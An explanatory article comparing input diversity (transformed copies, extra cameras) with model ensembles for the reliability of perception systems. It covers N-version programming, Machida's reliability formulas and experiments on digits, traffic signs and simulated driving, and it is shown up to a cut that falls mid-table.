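# Input diversity versus model ensembles for robust machine perception

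## What does it mean to diversify the inputs or the models?

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into labels, object boxes or maps that other software acts on. Most perception systems now use neural networks, which learn their task from examples and sometimes make mistakes. An old way to compensate for unreliable components is redundancy, which here means producing several answers and combining them. The answers can come from several models, which is the better-known method but requires more resources, or from one model that receives several versions of the same scene. Developers can also vary the data used to train a single model. The question is how far variety in the inputs or training data can replace multiple models.

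### Reading a stop sign

A car approaching a stop sign may face either of two tasks. In image classification, the model receives an image (say, a crop that contains only the sign) and returns one label for the whole image, usually with a probability for each possible label. In object detection, the model has to find the sign first. Casado-García and Heras, in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, define a detector as a function that takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box, a category and a confidence score. A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, list three for a sign that is present: no box, a box with the wrong category, or a box that fits badly. A detector can also report a sign where there is none.

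Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a car's model trained only on photographs of dry, sunny streets may misread a stop sign half covered in snow. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The best-known examples are altered stop signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier return the attackers' chosen label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The label in the laboratory test was "Speed Limit 45", according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

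Those figures are for a classifier. Later the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that such signs did not fool standard object detectors, but attackers have since learned to hide signs from detectors too. An attack's effect on the road also depends heavily on the rest of the car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial car models. The attack had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, although it worked every time against certain functions.

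High test accuracy does not rule out either problem. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that the developers held back from training, and these usually come from the same collection as the training images. If P is the distribution behind that collection, test accuracy estimates the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the model, x is an image drawn from P and y is its true label. Under distribution shift, the images come from a different distribution, Q. If snowy signs make up one test image in ten thousand, a model that misreads all of them can still score 99.99% and then fail often in winter, when snowy signs are common. Developers cannot solve this by collecting every input in advance, because most inputs in practical use will not have been in the training set, as Machida points out in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*.

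An attacker searches near an image x for an altered version that the model gets wrong, rather than drawing images from a distribution. A model can be right on every test image even when such a version lies close to each one. Researchers therefore separately report robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within stated limits.

### Where variety can enter

Developers can add variety to a perception system at four points, and the earliest is the training data. They can collect pictures from more places and seasons, augment them (add altered copies of existing pictures) or generate new ones. Diversifying the training data still produces a single model that gives one answer at run time.

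Diversity can also come from the sensors. A second camera mounted a metre to the side views the sign from a different angle, and glare that blinds one lens may miss the other. Software can also make several versions of a single image by shifting it, compressing it or adding noise. Such a change, made before the model receives the image, is called an input transformation. Running one model on several transformed copies and combining the predictions is called test-time augmentation. Separate sensor views and transformed copies both count as input diversity, but only a separate view can add information about the scene that the original image lacks.

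Finally, the models can differ, and Machida lists algorithms, parameters, training sets, developers and programming languages as sources of variety. These all describe how people build the models, but model diversity in the useful sense is the degree to which the models err on different inputs. A model ensemble is a set of models whose outputs the system combines into one. In a deep ensemble, the most common kind for neural networks, the members share one design and train separately from different random initial weights.

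The *N-version Machine Learning System* page of Machida's Laboratory for System Dependability gives the example of a car with two cameras that has to recognise a traffic light. The car can run two models on one camera's image, one model on both cameras' images, or two models, each on a different camera's image. All three are N-version systems, which compare N outputs from different models, different inputs or both.

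In Machida's analysis, a system with two outputs fails only when both are wrong. Its success rate is therefore its coverage, the share of cases in which at least one of the N outputs is correct. Certainty is the share in which all N are correct. Suppose two outputs are each wrong in 10% of cases. If they are never wrong together, coverage is 100% and certainty is 80%; if they are always wrong together, both figures are 90%. So a low error correlation (the tendency of two outputs to be wrong on the same cases) raises coverage but also produces more disagreements for the system to resolve. If one output is a correct "stop" and the other is "speed limit 45", the system can't tell from the outputs alone which is right, so a car may act on the wrong one even when coverage is perfect.

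### A transformed copy as a second model

Let f be a model and T a transformation, such as a shift of the image by three pixels. Applying T before f gives g(x) = f(T(x)), which also maps images to labels but is generally a different function from f. If E is the set of images on which f errs, then g errs on exactly the images that T maps into E, so f and g both err on x only when x and T(x) are both in E. Two separately trained models also have error sets that overlap to some extent. A combiner that receives only outputs has no information about which arrangement produced them, so Casado-García and Heras use one procedure for both.

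A transformed copy of the input acts as a second model that needs no extra training or stored weights. Ten transformations turn one network into ten functions, although each copy still needs its own pass through the network.

The copies share their weights, which limits what they can add. If f gives the same answer for T(x) as for x on every image, then g is identical to f and the copy adds nothing. Ordinary training makes this more likely, because developers often augment the training data with the same shifts and crops they might want to use at run time. A stronger transformation gives more variety, until it makes the sign unrecognizable. Transformations are also unlikely to fill some gaps in what f has learned. For example, Japanese stop signs are inverted red triangles. If f was trained only on octagonal stop signs, shifting or compressing an image of the triangle is unlikely to make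 it answer "stop", but a second model with Japanese streets in its training data might give that answer.

T must also preserve the right answer. Mirroring an image doesn't always do this, because it turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow. A flip also moves a detector's boxes. In an image of width W, a box of width w whose left edge is at a ends up with its left edge at W − a − w, and the software has to undo this before it can compare the copies. According to Casado-García and Heras, this complication is why earlier work on detectors had kept to colour changes, which leave every box in place.

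Write the k-th output as f_k(T_k(x)), where T_k transforms the input x and f_k is the model applied to the result. Test-time augmentation uses a single f with many T_k, while a model ensemble uses many f_k with no transformation. Both can also vary, as in the method of Wu and colleagues, which generates each detector by adding a small random update to the weights of a fixed base detector and then pairs it with its own random transformation.

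### Turning several outputs into one

Systems usually combine classifier outputs by averaging or by majority vote. To average, the system takes the mean of the probabilities that the N outputs assign to each label and returns the label with the highest mean. In a majority vote, each output counts once, for its top label, and a label wins with more than half the votes. The two methods can disagree. Suppose three outputs give "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and give "speed limit 45" the remainder. The mean for "stop" is about 0.57, so averaging returns "stop", while the majority vote returns "speed limit 45" by two to one. Averaging lets one confident output outweigh two less confident ones, which helps only if the confidence is justified.

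Detectors return lists of boxes, so the system must first decide which boxes refer to the same object. Casado-García and Heras pool all the boxes and group those that have the same category and overlap enough. Their measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the threshold is 0.5. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them 30 pixels to the right of the other, share 7,000 pixels out of 13,000 and pass with 0.54. At 40 pixels apart they fail. The system then applies one of three rules:

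- affirmative: keep every group, even if only one output contains the object;
- consensus: keep a group if more than half of the outputs contain it;
- unanimous: keep a group only if all of them do.

Within each surviving group a routine called non-maximum suppression removes the redundant boxes.

The affirmative rule misses the fewest objects but accumulates every detector's false alarms. The unanimous rule does the reverse. Consensus falls between them, and Casado-García and Heras found that either of the other rules can beat it, depending on the detectors. If the detectors seldom raise false alarms but often miss objects, the affirmative rule may be best.

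When some predictions miss a stop sign, the affirmative rule usually still reports it, since one correct box is enough. The rule helps much less when a sign is misread. A "stop" box and a "speed limit 45" box on the same spot have different categories, so the rule groups them separately and keeps both, and the driving software still has to choose between them. Wu and colleagues, who by default keep any detection from any of ten generated detectors, describe another problem. Attacked signs and harmless background clutter both tend to get low confidence scores, so a threshold low enough to recover the sign also lets in the clutter.

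Commercial cars seem to do something similar over time. Wang and colleagues found that the systems they studied commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker therefore needs only one success to make a false sign appear, but must succeed every time the system could detect and store a real sign to keep it hidden.

### The same question in software engineering

Running identical copies of a program on three identical processors helps protect against random hardware failures but not against faults in the program, because the same fault produces the same wrong output in every copy. In 1977 Avizienis and Chen defined N-version programming, in which separate teams write functionally equivalent programs from one specification and the system compares the results. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls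 and reactor protection among its uses. Machida's architecture is modelled on N-version programming.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red if they disagreed. Two versions are enough there because a red signal is safe. A car that braked hard at every disagreement would be a hazard, so its system has to produce a usable output even when the versions disagree.

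Knight and Leveson questioned the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in a million. To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on a million more, with their output checked against a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example,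 four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong at limited precision.

Critics objected to the use of students. Bishop raises the more interesting objection that the anti-missile specification combines many conditions through "or" gates, which hide internal errors on most inputs and expose them on the same few. The problem may therefore be close to a worst case for joint failures. Theory still supports the general finding. If some inputs are harder than others for every programmer, failures will cluster on them, and the same is plausibly true of neural networks, for example when a sign is seen in low sun. Bishop adds that, in theory, joint failures can be rarer than they would be if failures were independent, provided the development methods differ enough that each finds different inputs hard.

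Knight and Leveson concluded that the method helps less than it would if failures were independent, not that it is useless. Later work supports this conclusion. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence of some gain over a single version. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and counted 429 joint failures against an expected 115. Majority voting among three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that across 224 programming problems, voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have brought, and voting among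 five achieved 44%.

The idea of varying the input instead came out of the same research. In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) proposed rerunning one program on re-expressed data, meaning different values that are logically equivalent for the task. Knight's (1987) project report, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, contains an early version of the paper that describes two designs. An N-copy system runs the program on N re-expressed inputs in parallel and votes, which is essentially test-time augmentation. A retry block runs the program once, checks the output with an acceptance test, and re-expresses the input only if the check fails.

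Ammann and Knight tested the retry block on seven known faults from the 1986 programs. Their transformation moved each radar point a small fixed distance in a random direction, to get the input out of the failure region, the part of the input space where the program goes wrong (the set E above). For four of the faults, a single retry with a shift of 0.001, on coordinates that run from −40 to 40, eliminated the failures. For the other three, three retries with a shift of 0.1 reduced the failure probability to 3%, 7% and 75% of its original value. The results vary because the failure regions differ enormously in size, and a small shift gets an input out of a small region more easily than out of a large one.

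These figures measure coverage, the share of cases in which at least one attempt was correct. Coverage equals the success rate only if the acceptance test is perfect. For stop signs, such a test would itself have to recognise stop signs, so a car that had one would not need the retries.

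## When would a second input be worth as much as a second model?

The simplest theory of input and model diversity assumes a perfect acceptance test, so a system fails only when both of its outputs are wrong. No car has such a test for stop signs. In 2019 Machida used this assumption to calculate the reliability of the three arrangements from the two-camera example. Under this assumption, the choice between a second model and a second image depends on whether two models are both wrong about the same image more or less often than one model is wrong about both images.

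### Two kinds of overlap

Let S be the set of possible inputs and E₁ the subset on which model 1 errs, so that its error rate is f₁ = |E₁|/|S|. Model 2 has an error set E₂ and an error rate f₂, and model 1 is at least as accurate as model 2. Machida measures the overlap between the models as

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁|,

which is the share of model 1's errors that model 2 also makes. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ from the same scene, the corresponding quantity is

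β = Pr[x₂ ∈ E₁ | x₁ ∈ E₁],

the probability that model 1 errs on the second input given that it erred on the first. Low values mean high diversity. Independent errors would give α = f₂ and β = f₁.

Two models both err on an input when it lies in both error sets, which has probability αf₁. One model errs on both of two inputs with probability βf₁. A second input is therefore worth more than a second model when β is below α. Suppose, as Machida does for illustration, that each model errs on 20% of inputs, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4. Two models on one input then fail 10% of the time, for a reliability of 0.90, and one model on two inputs fails 8% of the time, for a reliability of 0.92.

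A second input can more easily outperform a second model if that model is weak. A second model that errs on 40% of inputs will also err on 40% of the inputs model 1 gets wrong, even if the two models' errors are independent. That gives α = 0.4, no better than the second input in the example.

For two models on two inputs, suppose model 1 has already erred on x₁. With probability β, x₂ is also an input that model 1 gets wrong, and model 2 then errs on it with probability α. With probability 1 − β, x₂ is an input that model 1 gets right. Such inputs make up 1 − f₁ of the total, and model 2 errs on f₂ − αf₁ of the total without model 1, so its chance of erring here is (f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁). Adding the two routes and multiplying by f₁ gives

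failure = f₁[βα + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁)/(1 − f₁)] = f₁[(β − f₁)α + (1 − β)f₂]/(1 − f₁).

In the example this is 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.075) = 0.055, so the reliability is 0.945.

Machida's paper ends with a shorter expression for the failure probability, f₁[(β − f₁)α + f₂], which gives a reliability of 0.94 and does not follow from the line before it. The case β = 1 shows that the longer formula is right. Model 1 then errs on the second input whenever it errs on the first, so the second input adds nothing and the system should fail exactly as often as two models on one input, in 10% of cases. The longer formula gives 10% and the shorter one 12%. The mistake is small and understates reliability. Wen and Machida (2022) use the longer formula in *Reliability Model and Analysis for Triple-model with Triple-input Machine Learning System*.

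With equal error rates f, the longer formula shows that two models on two inputs are more reliable than either simpler arrangement whenever α and β both lie between f and 1, meaning that errors are positively but not perfectly correlated. Machida's *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* (2021) restates the model in matrix form and similarly concludes that using both kinds of diversity tends to be preferable except in limiting cases. The University of Tsukuba's *Theoretical Model for Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Systems*, a summary of the journal version from 2023, describes the combination as the most stable way to improve reliability under commonly assumed conditions.

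The example has an exception at α = 0, where two models never fail together if they receive the same image. If they receive separate images, they fail together in 3% of cases, because each may receive an image it gets wrong.

The derivation also makes the doubtful assumption that model 1's error on x₁ affects model 2's chances on x₂ only through model 1's result on x₂. But if model 1 misread x₁ because of fog, the fog is probably in x₂ as well, and it may make model 2 more likely to err even if model 1 gets x₂ right. In a later talk, Machida (2025) kept the two conditional probabilities for model 2 as separate parameters and used the independence assumption only for a numerical example. In the case above, model 2's chance of erring on an x₂ that model 1 gets right is 0.125. If shared fog raised it to one third, two models on two inputs would be no more reliable than one model on two inputs.

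### The value of the selector

All these reliabilities are coverage figures. They assume a perfect selector, meaning something that picks the correct output whenever there is one. If every output errs in 20% of cases, the example works out as follows:

| Arrangement | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, one input | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| One model, two inputs | 68% | 24% | 8% |
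| Two models, two inputs | 65.5% | 29% | 5.5% |

A system that picked one of the two outputs at random would be right 80% of the time in every row, the same as a single model. Diversity moves cases into the middle column, and the whole gain depends on how the system handles them. A selector that picks the right output in 70% of disagreements would score 84%, 84.8% and 85.8%. The arrangements would rank in the same order, but the advantage of a second input over a second model would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.8.

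The affirmative rule is nearly as good as a perfect selector if missing a sign is the only dangerous error, but not if the outputs disagree about the label.

Machida's 2025 talk avoids the problem by changing the rule. The system gives an output only when both versions agree, and reliability is the probability that it does not output an error. The same formulas then apply without a selector, though they are slightly pessimistic because two wrong outputs may disagree, in which case the system outputs nothing. But in the example the system would give no output in at least 20% to 29% of cases, and a moving car needs an output in those cases too.

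In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) argue more generally that reliability lies between certainty and coverage under any voting rule, because voting cannot correct an error that all versions share and should never discard an answer that all of them got right. They, too, do not count withheld answers as failures.

The bounds can be far apart, and a system may not get near the upper one. Nagao and Machida increased the number of cameras on a simulated car from one to five, using the same detector, and coverage rose from 0.806 to 0.903. But the combined output's mAP (mean average precision, the standard score for object detectors, from 0 to 1) fell from 0.522 to 0.387 under the affirmative rule, and fell further under the other two rules. The extra cameras did worse on their own, partly because Nagao and Machida scored them on the objects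 visible from the central camera.

### What a majority vote needs

A majority vote replaces the selector but needs at least three outputs. Let p₁₂ be the probability that outputs 1 and 2 are both wrong, with p₁₃ and p₂₃ defined in the same way, and let p₁₂₃ be the probability that all three are wrong. The vote fails when two or more outputs are wrong. The sum p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ counts each case with exactly two wrong outputs once, but counts each case with three wrong outputs three times. Removing the two surplus counts gives

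failure = p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ − 2p₁₂₃.

The formula treats two different wrong answers as a failure too, since they leave no majority for the right one.

Machida gives this formula in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* and rearranges it into a simple test. The vote beats the best single model only if the cases in which that model alone is wrong outnumber the cases in which it alone is right. Adding two mediocre models to a good one can easily fail this test, because they can outvote the good one when it is right. Three classifiers of handwritten digits failed it, with a reliability of 0.9807 for the vote and 0.9891 for the best classifier. If their errors had been independent, the vote's reliability would have been 0.9985.

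To see how much overlap a vote can tolerate, take three models with the same error rate f and the same pairwise overlap α. Each pair is wrong together with probability αf. Wen and Machida approximate the triple overlap by a product, here α²f, which amounts to assuming that once one model has erred, the other two err independently. The vote then fails with probability

αf(3 − 2α),

which is below f only when α is below one half. At α = 0.5, three models that vote are exactly as unreliable as one. The same holds for one model on three inputs, with β in place of α. This is why Wen and Machida find that three models can do worse than a single one when their errors overlap heavily.

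The approximation matters a good deal. With f = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the pairwise figures allow p₁₂₃ to be anything from 0, where the vote fails in 30% of cases, to 0.1, where it fails in 10%. For a given pairwise overlap, the vote fails less often when all three outputs are wrong on the same cases, because each such case includes all three pairwise overlaps but counts as only one failure, whereas the same overlaps on separate cases would produce three.

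With the product approximation and the values used earlier, a majority vote has a reliability of 0.80 for three models on one input, 0.824 for one model on three inputs, and about 0.865 for three models on three inputs. The two-output systems, which were assumed to have perfect selectors, had 0.90, 0.92 and 0.945. Wen and Machida also find that two models on two inputs tend to beat three on three, and attribute this to the different decision rules. This finding is not a reason to build two versions instead of three, because the comparison gives the pair a perfect selector, which nobody has.

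In *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics*, Wen and Machida (2023) tested the formulas on five collections of traffic-sign images, using three networks and three versions of each image: the original, one with added noise and one rotated by five degrees. The predicted reliabilities were mostly within 0.017 of the observed ones, and for some collections fewer than a few thousand images were enough to estimate the overlaps well. This accuracy is useful, but 0.017 is nearly as large as the gap between a second input and a second model in the worked example.

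The predictions were worse only for one model on three inputs. Wen and Machida tried five forms of the term for the triple overlap, and none was clearly better than the rest. One plausible explanation is that an image a network gets wrong in two versions is hard for that network, so it will probably get a third version wrong too, more often than a product of pairwise figures would suggest.

### Averaging scores

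When a system averages its outputs, the benefit again depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose each of M outputs gives a score for "stop" that deviates from the ideal score by a random error with variance s², and that any two of these errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is Ms² from the individual errors plus M(M − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

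s²[r + (1 − r)/M].

Only the part (1 − r)/M shrinks as outputs are added. At r = 0.5, two outputs reduce the variance to 75% of s², five to 60% and ten to 55%, but it never falls below 50%. At r = 0.8, the figures are 90%, 84% and 82%, with a floor of 80%. So if two separately trained models have an error correlation of 0.5 and transformed copies have one of 0.8, averaging two models reduces the variance more than averaging any number of copies. If the correlations are swapped, averaging two copies reduces it more than averaging any number of models.

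This comparison can be wrong for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that all outputs have the same variance, but a rotated or noisy copy is often harder to read than the original, so its score may be less accurate as well as correlated with the original's. Second, averaging reduces only the random part of the error, so if every output scores snowy signs too low by the same amount, the average will be too low by that amount.

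Averaging seems to make better use of three models than voting. In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) took 14 classifiers of varied design and formed all 364 possible groups of three. Under majority voting, the vast majority of groups were less accurate than their own best member. Under averaging, this was no longer generally true. The members differed widely in accuracy, which makes it likely that two weaker models will outvote a better one.

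### Why errors overlap

Two models from software reliability, by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) and by Littlewood and Miller (1989), explain where the overlap comes from. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) uses both to study pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. The argument applies to neural networks with little change.

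Imagine training a network many times by the same process. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the share of the resulting networks that err on x. Two networks drawn independently from this process both err on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance over inputs. Independent failures would give only (E[θ])². The variance can't be negative, so two networks from the same process fail together at least as often as independence implies, and strictly more often if some inputs are harder than others. Nobody needs to have copied anybody else's mistake for this to happen.

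For example, suppose a fifth of all images show snow, and a training process produces networks that err on 80% of snowy images and 5% of the rest. The average error rate is 20%. Two such networks err together on 13% of images, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, so α is 0.65. The networks in a deep ensemble also come from a single training process, so their errors overlap in the same way.

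Littlewood and Miller let the two versions come from different processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability of a joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

and the covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Pair the network above with one that errs on 5% of snowy images and 23.75% of the others, perhaps because its developers collected their data in the north. It is no more accurate overall, but the pair errs together on only 1.75% of images, less than half the figure for independent errors.

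For the two networks to err together less often than independent networks would, images that are hard for one process have to be relatively easy for the other. Rosales and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the negative correlation as a consequence of different difficulty functions. If process B errs on 60% of snowy images and 10% of the rest, its difficulty function differs from A's, but the two networks still err together on 10% of images, which gives α = 0.5, the value in Machida's example.

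The same algebra applies to input diversity. For a fixed network, let φ(x) be the probability that it errs on a randomly transformed copy of x. The network errs on both of two independently transformed copies with probability E[φ²], which again equals the probability under independent errors, (E[φ])², plus the variance of φ. Using copies from one family of random transformations therefore cannot, on average, make joint errors less likely than they would be if errors were independent. Combining different kinds of transformation could in principle, for the reason Littlewood and Miller give.

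If the average error rates are equal, a second copy is worth more than a retrained network exactly when φ varies less from image to image than θ does. Suppose the network's errors all lie in blind spots that no small shift can get an image out of. Then φ is 1 inside them and 0 elsewhere, its variance is as large as possible, and β is 1. Retraining would move at least some of the blind spots, so a second network would help more. But some errors depend on exact pixel values, and a shift may correct those about as often as retraining would. Retraining on the same data is also unlikely to help more than a shift with signs that the data lacks, such as the Japanese triangles.

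## What do direct comparisons find?

Researchers have to measure how much the errors of real models and inputs overlap. Machida did this for image classifiers in 2019. The same laboratory has since compared object detectors and put several detectors in control of a simulated car.

### Adding one output

Machida used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The baseline was a small convolutional network, which passes the same filters over every part of an image. It misread 109 test digits. Machida then obtained more answers for the same digits from three sources:

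- altered copies, which the baseline network read again: one shifted two pixels to the left, one rotated 20 degrees clockwise and one with added noise;
- other network designs: a dense network, which has no convolutional layers, and an expanded network, which has one more than the baseline;
- other learning algorithms: a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes.

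The table pairs the baseline with each addition. The last two columns follow from the two before them.

| Second output | Its errors | Errors shared with the baseline | Baseline errors it gets right | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted copy | 393 | 70 | 39 | 323 |
| Rotated copy | 691 | 76 | 33 | 615 |
| Noisy copy | 128 | 93 | 16 | 35 |
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 27 | 211 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 36 | 223 |
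| Dense network | 155 | 56 | 53 | 99 |
| Expanded network | 89 | 46 | 63 | 43 |

All of these overlaps are far larger than independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, the shifted copy would share about four errors with the baseline instead of 70, and the expanded network would share one instead of 46.

The shifted copy shares fewer errors with the baseline than either of the other learning algorithms does, and the rotated copy shares fewer than the random forest. But both of the other networks share fewer than any of the copies. On coverage alone, whether a copy is better than a second model therefore depends on which second model a developer would use.

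The copies look worse once new errors count too. Only one of the baseline and the shifted copy is right on 362 digits, and on 323 of those it is the baseline. A selector with no other information should therefore always keep the baseline's answer, so the copy adds nothing. The expanded network does better against the baseline, and is right on 63 of the 106 digits that only one of the two networks gets right. That is partly because it is a better network. A developer who had both would make it the baseline. The original network would then correct 43 of the expanded network's 89 errors and add 63 new ones, which is still a better ratio of corrections to new errors than any of the copies offers.

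Machida's copies also show the trade-off between mild and strong transformations. Noise changed few answers, so the noisy copy repeated 85% of the baseline's errors. Rotation changed many answers, mostly for the worse, and its effect varied a lot between digits. Errors rose from 11 to 147 on sevens but only from 3 to 5 on zeros.

### Whole sets of outputs

Machida also combined the outputs into sets and repeated the experiment on a Belgian dataset of 62 traffic sign types. The baseline network misclassified 130 of the dataset's 2,520 test images.

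| Test images | Outputs | Errors of the best single output | No output right | Some right, some wrong | No correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One network, four versions of the image | 109 | 43 | 930 | at least 153 |
| Digits | Three network designs | 89 | 29 | 205 | 90 |
| Digits | Three learning algorithms | 109 | 66 | 373 | 193 |
| Signs | One network, four versions of the image | 130 | 87 | 774 | at least 240 |
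| Signs | Three network designs | 130 | 64 | 257 | 149 |
| Signs | Three learning algorithms | 130 | 86 | 395 | 230 |

On the digits, coverage is 99.57% for the four versions of the image, 99.71% for the three network designs and 99.34% for the three learning algorithms. This comparison favors the image versions because they produce four outputs rather than three, and an extra output can never lower coverage. On the signs, the image versions lose their advantage over the learning algorithms.

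The sets differ more in certainty. On the digits, certainty is 90.3% for the versions of the image, 97.7% for the network designs and 95.6% for the learning algorithms. On the signs, it is 65.8%, 87.3% and 80.9%, respectively.

Low certainty matters when disagreement is treated as a sign of error and the system then discards the output or raises an alarm, which is one of the uses Machida recommends. With four versions of each digit, the system would raise 930 alarms on digits that at least one output gets right and expose 66 of the baseline's 109 errors, or one error for every 14 alarms. With three network designs, it would raise 205 alarms and expose 80 errors, or one for every two or three alarms. On the signs, it would expose one error for every 18 alarms with versions of the image and one for every four with network designs.

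The copies did worst on stop signs. The baseline misread 3 of the 45 stop signs in the test set, and it misread the same 3 in every altered copy, so coverage did not improve. It also misread 13 of the shifted stop signs and 31 of the rotated ones. Certainty fell from 0.9333 to 0.2889, as all four versions gave the right answer for only 13 signs. The three network designs covered all 45 signs, with a certainty of 0.8889, because the dense network misread no stop signs, even though it made almost twice as many errors as the baseline on the whole collection.

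Machida concludes that input diversity is a poor option in this case. Three errors are too few to support a more general conclusion, and no model made an error on any version of the 61 "no entry" signs. Machida also used the same alterations as for the digits, and a rotation of 20 degrees was evidently too much for this network.

### Choosing better alterations

Takahashi, Machida and Wen studied how to choose image alterations in a 2022 conference paper on three-version image classifiers. KAKEN's *2022 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*, from Japan's database of publicly funded research, summarises the project. The researchers developed a measure, called the neuron coverage improvement rate, of how an altered image changes the pattern of active neurons in the network. In their experiments, this measure could guide the search for alterations that make the system more reliable.

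The idea is plausible because a copy that activates different neurons is more likely to produce a different answer. But a different answer is useful only if it is right when the first one is wrong, and a badly chosen rotation probably also changes a network's activity a lot.

In a 2023 study of traffic signs, Wen and Machida used a much milder rotation and the networks LeNet, AlexNet and ResNet50. They found that three-version systems could be more reliable than single models, and they recommend that designers give each of the three networks a different version of the image. This supports using both kinds of diversity together, but it does not establish that altered copies could replace the extra networks.

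### What a vote delivers

The last column of the table above shows how much of the coverage a plain majority vote would deliver. For three outputs, the number of images the vote gets wrong can be calculated from Machida's totals. It equals the sum of all three outputs' errors, minus the number of images with at least one error, minus the number with three. This counts each image with two or three errors once and leaves out images with only one. The three learning algorithms made 698 errors on 439 digits, 66 of which all three got wrong, so the vote fails on 698 − 439 − 66 = 193. This matches the earlier figures of 0.9807 for the vote and 0.9891 for the baseline network alone. The random forest and the support vector machine correct the network on 20 digits but outvote it on 104 that it had classified correctly.

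The three network designs are better matched, and their vote fails on 90 digits, one more than the expanded network alone. On the signs, both votes do worse than the baseline. Even on the stop signs, where the three networks have perfect coverage, their vote gets two wrong, while the dense network alone gets none.

With four versions of each image, the error totals give only a minimum for the number of digits without a correct majority. The four versions produced 1,321 errors on 973 digits. All four got 43 of these digits wrong, which accounts for 172 errors and leaves 1,149 on the other 930 digits. Counting one error for each of those digits leaves 219 more. Each digit can have at most two of these, so they fall on at least 110 digits. Including the 43, at least 153 digits have fewer than three right answers out of four, and so no correct majority. The original images alone produced 109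 errors.

Every set in the table therefore has higher coverage than its best member, but no set's majority vote beats that member. Averaging the probabilities might have done better, as it did for Rosales and colleagues, but Machida's counts cover only the labels.

Stronger networks have the same difficulty. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) tested networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The best single network, ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored 0.9175. A vote among ViT and two convolutional networks scored 0.9336 but gave no output for 3.87% of the images because all three networks disagreed.

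The score evidently does not count those images as failures. A four-network vote in the same study scored 0.9549 but gave no output for 10.99% of the images, so it could have been right on at most 89% of them. If missing answers count as failures, the three-network vote scores just under 0.90 and the four-network vote about 0.85, both worse than ViT alone.

Afrin and Machida also tried a system that always answers. If the two convolutional networks agree, it uses their label. Otherwise it uses ViT's. The best trio scored 0.9177, or two more correct images in 10,000 than ViT alone. The gain was larger when the members were closer in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a trio built around a different transformer scored 0.9808, while its best member scored 0.9771. Several models can thus be more accurate than one, but adding weaker models to a clearly superior one is unlikely to help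 much.

### Five cameras or five detectors

Nagao and Machida compared input diversity with model diversity for object detection. They drove a car through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras set in a row 30 centimetres apart. To test input diversity, they gave images from one to five cameras to a small detector called YOLOv8n. To test model diversity, they gave the centre camera's images to one to five detectors of different designs. Both tests started with YOLOv8n on the centre camera. The mAP figures below are for the consensus rule.

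| Outputs | Coverage, cameras | mAP, cameras | Coverage, models | mAP, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.436 | 0.904 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.402 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
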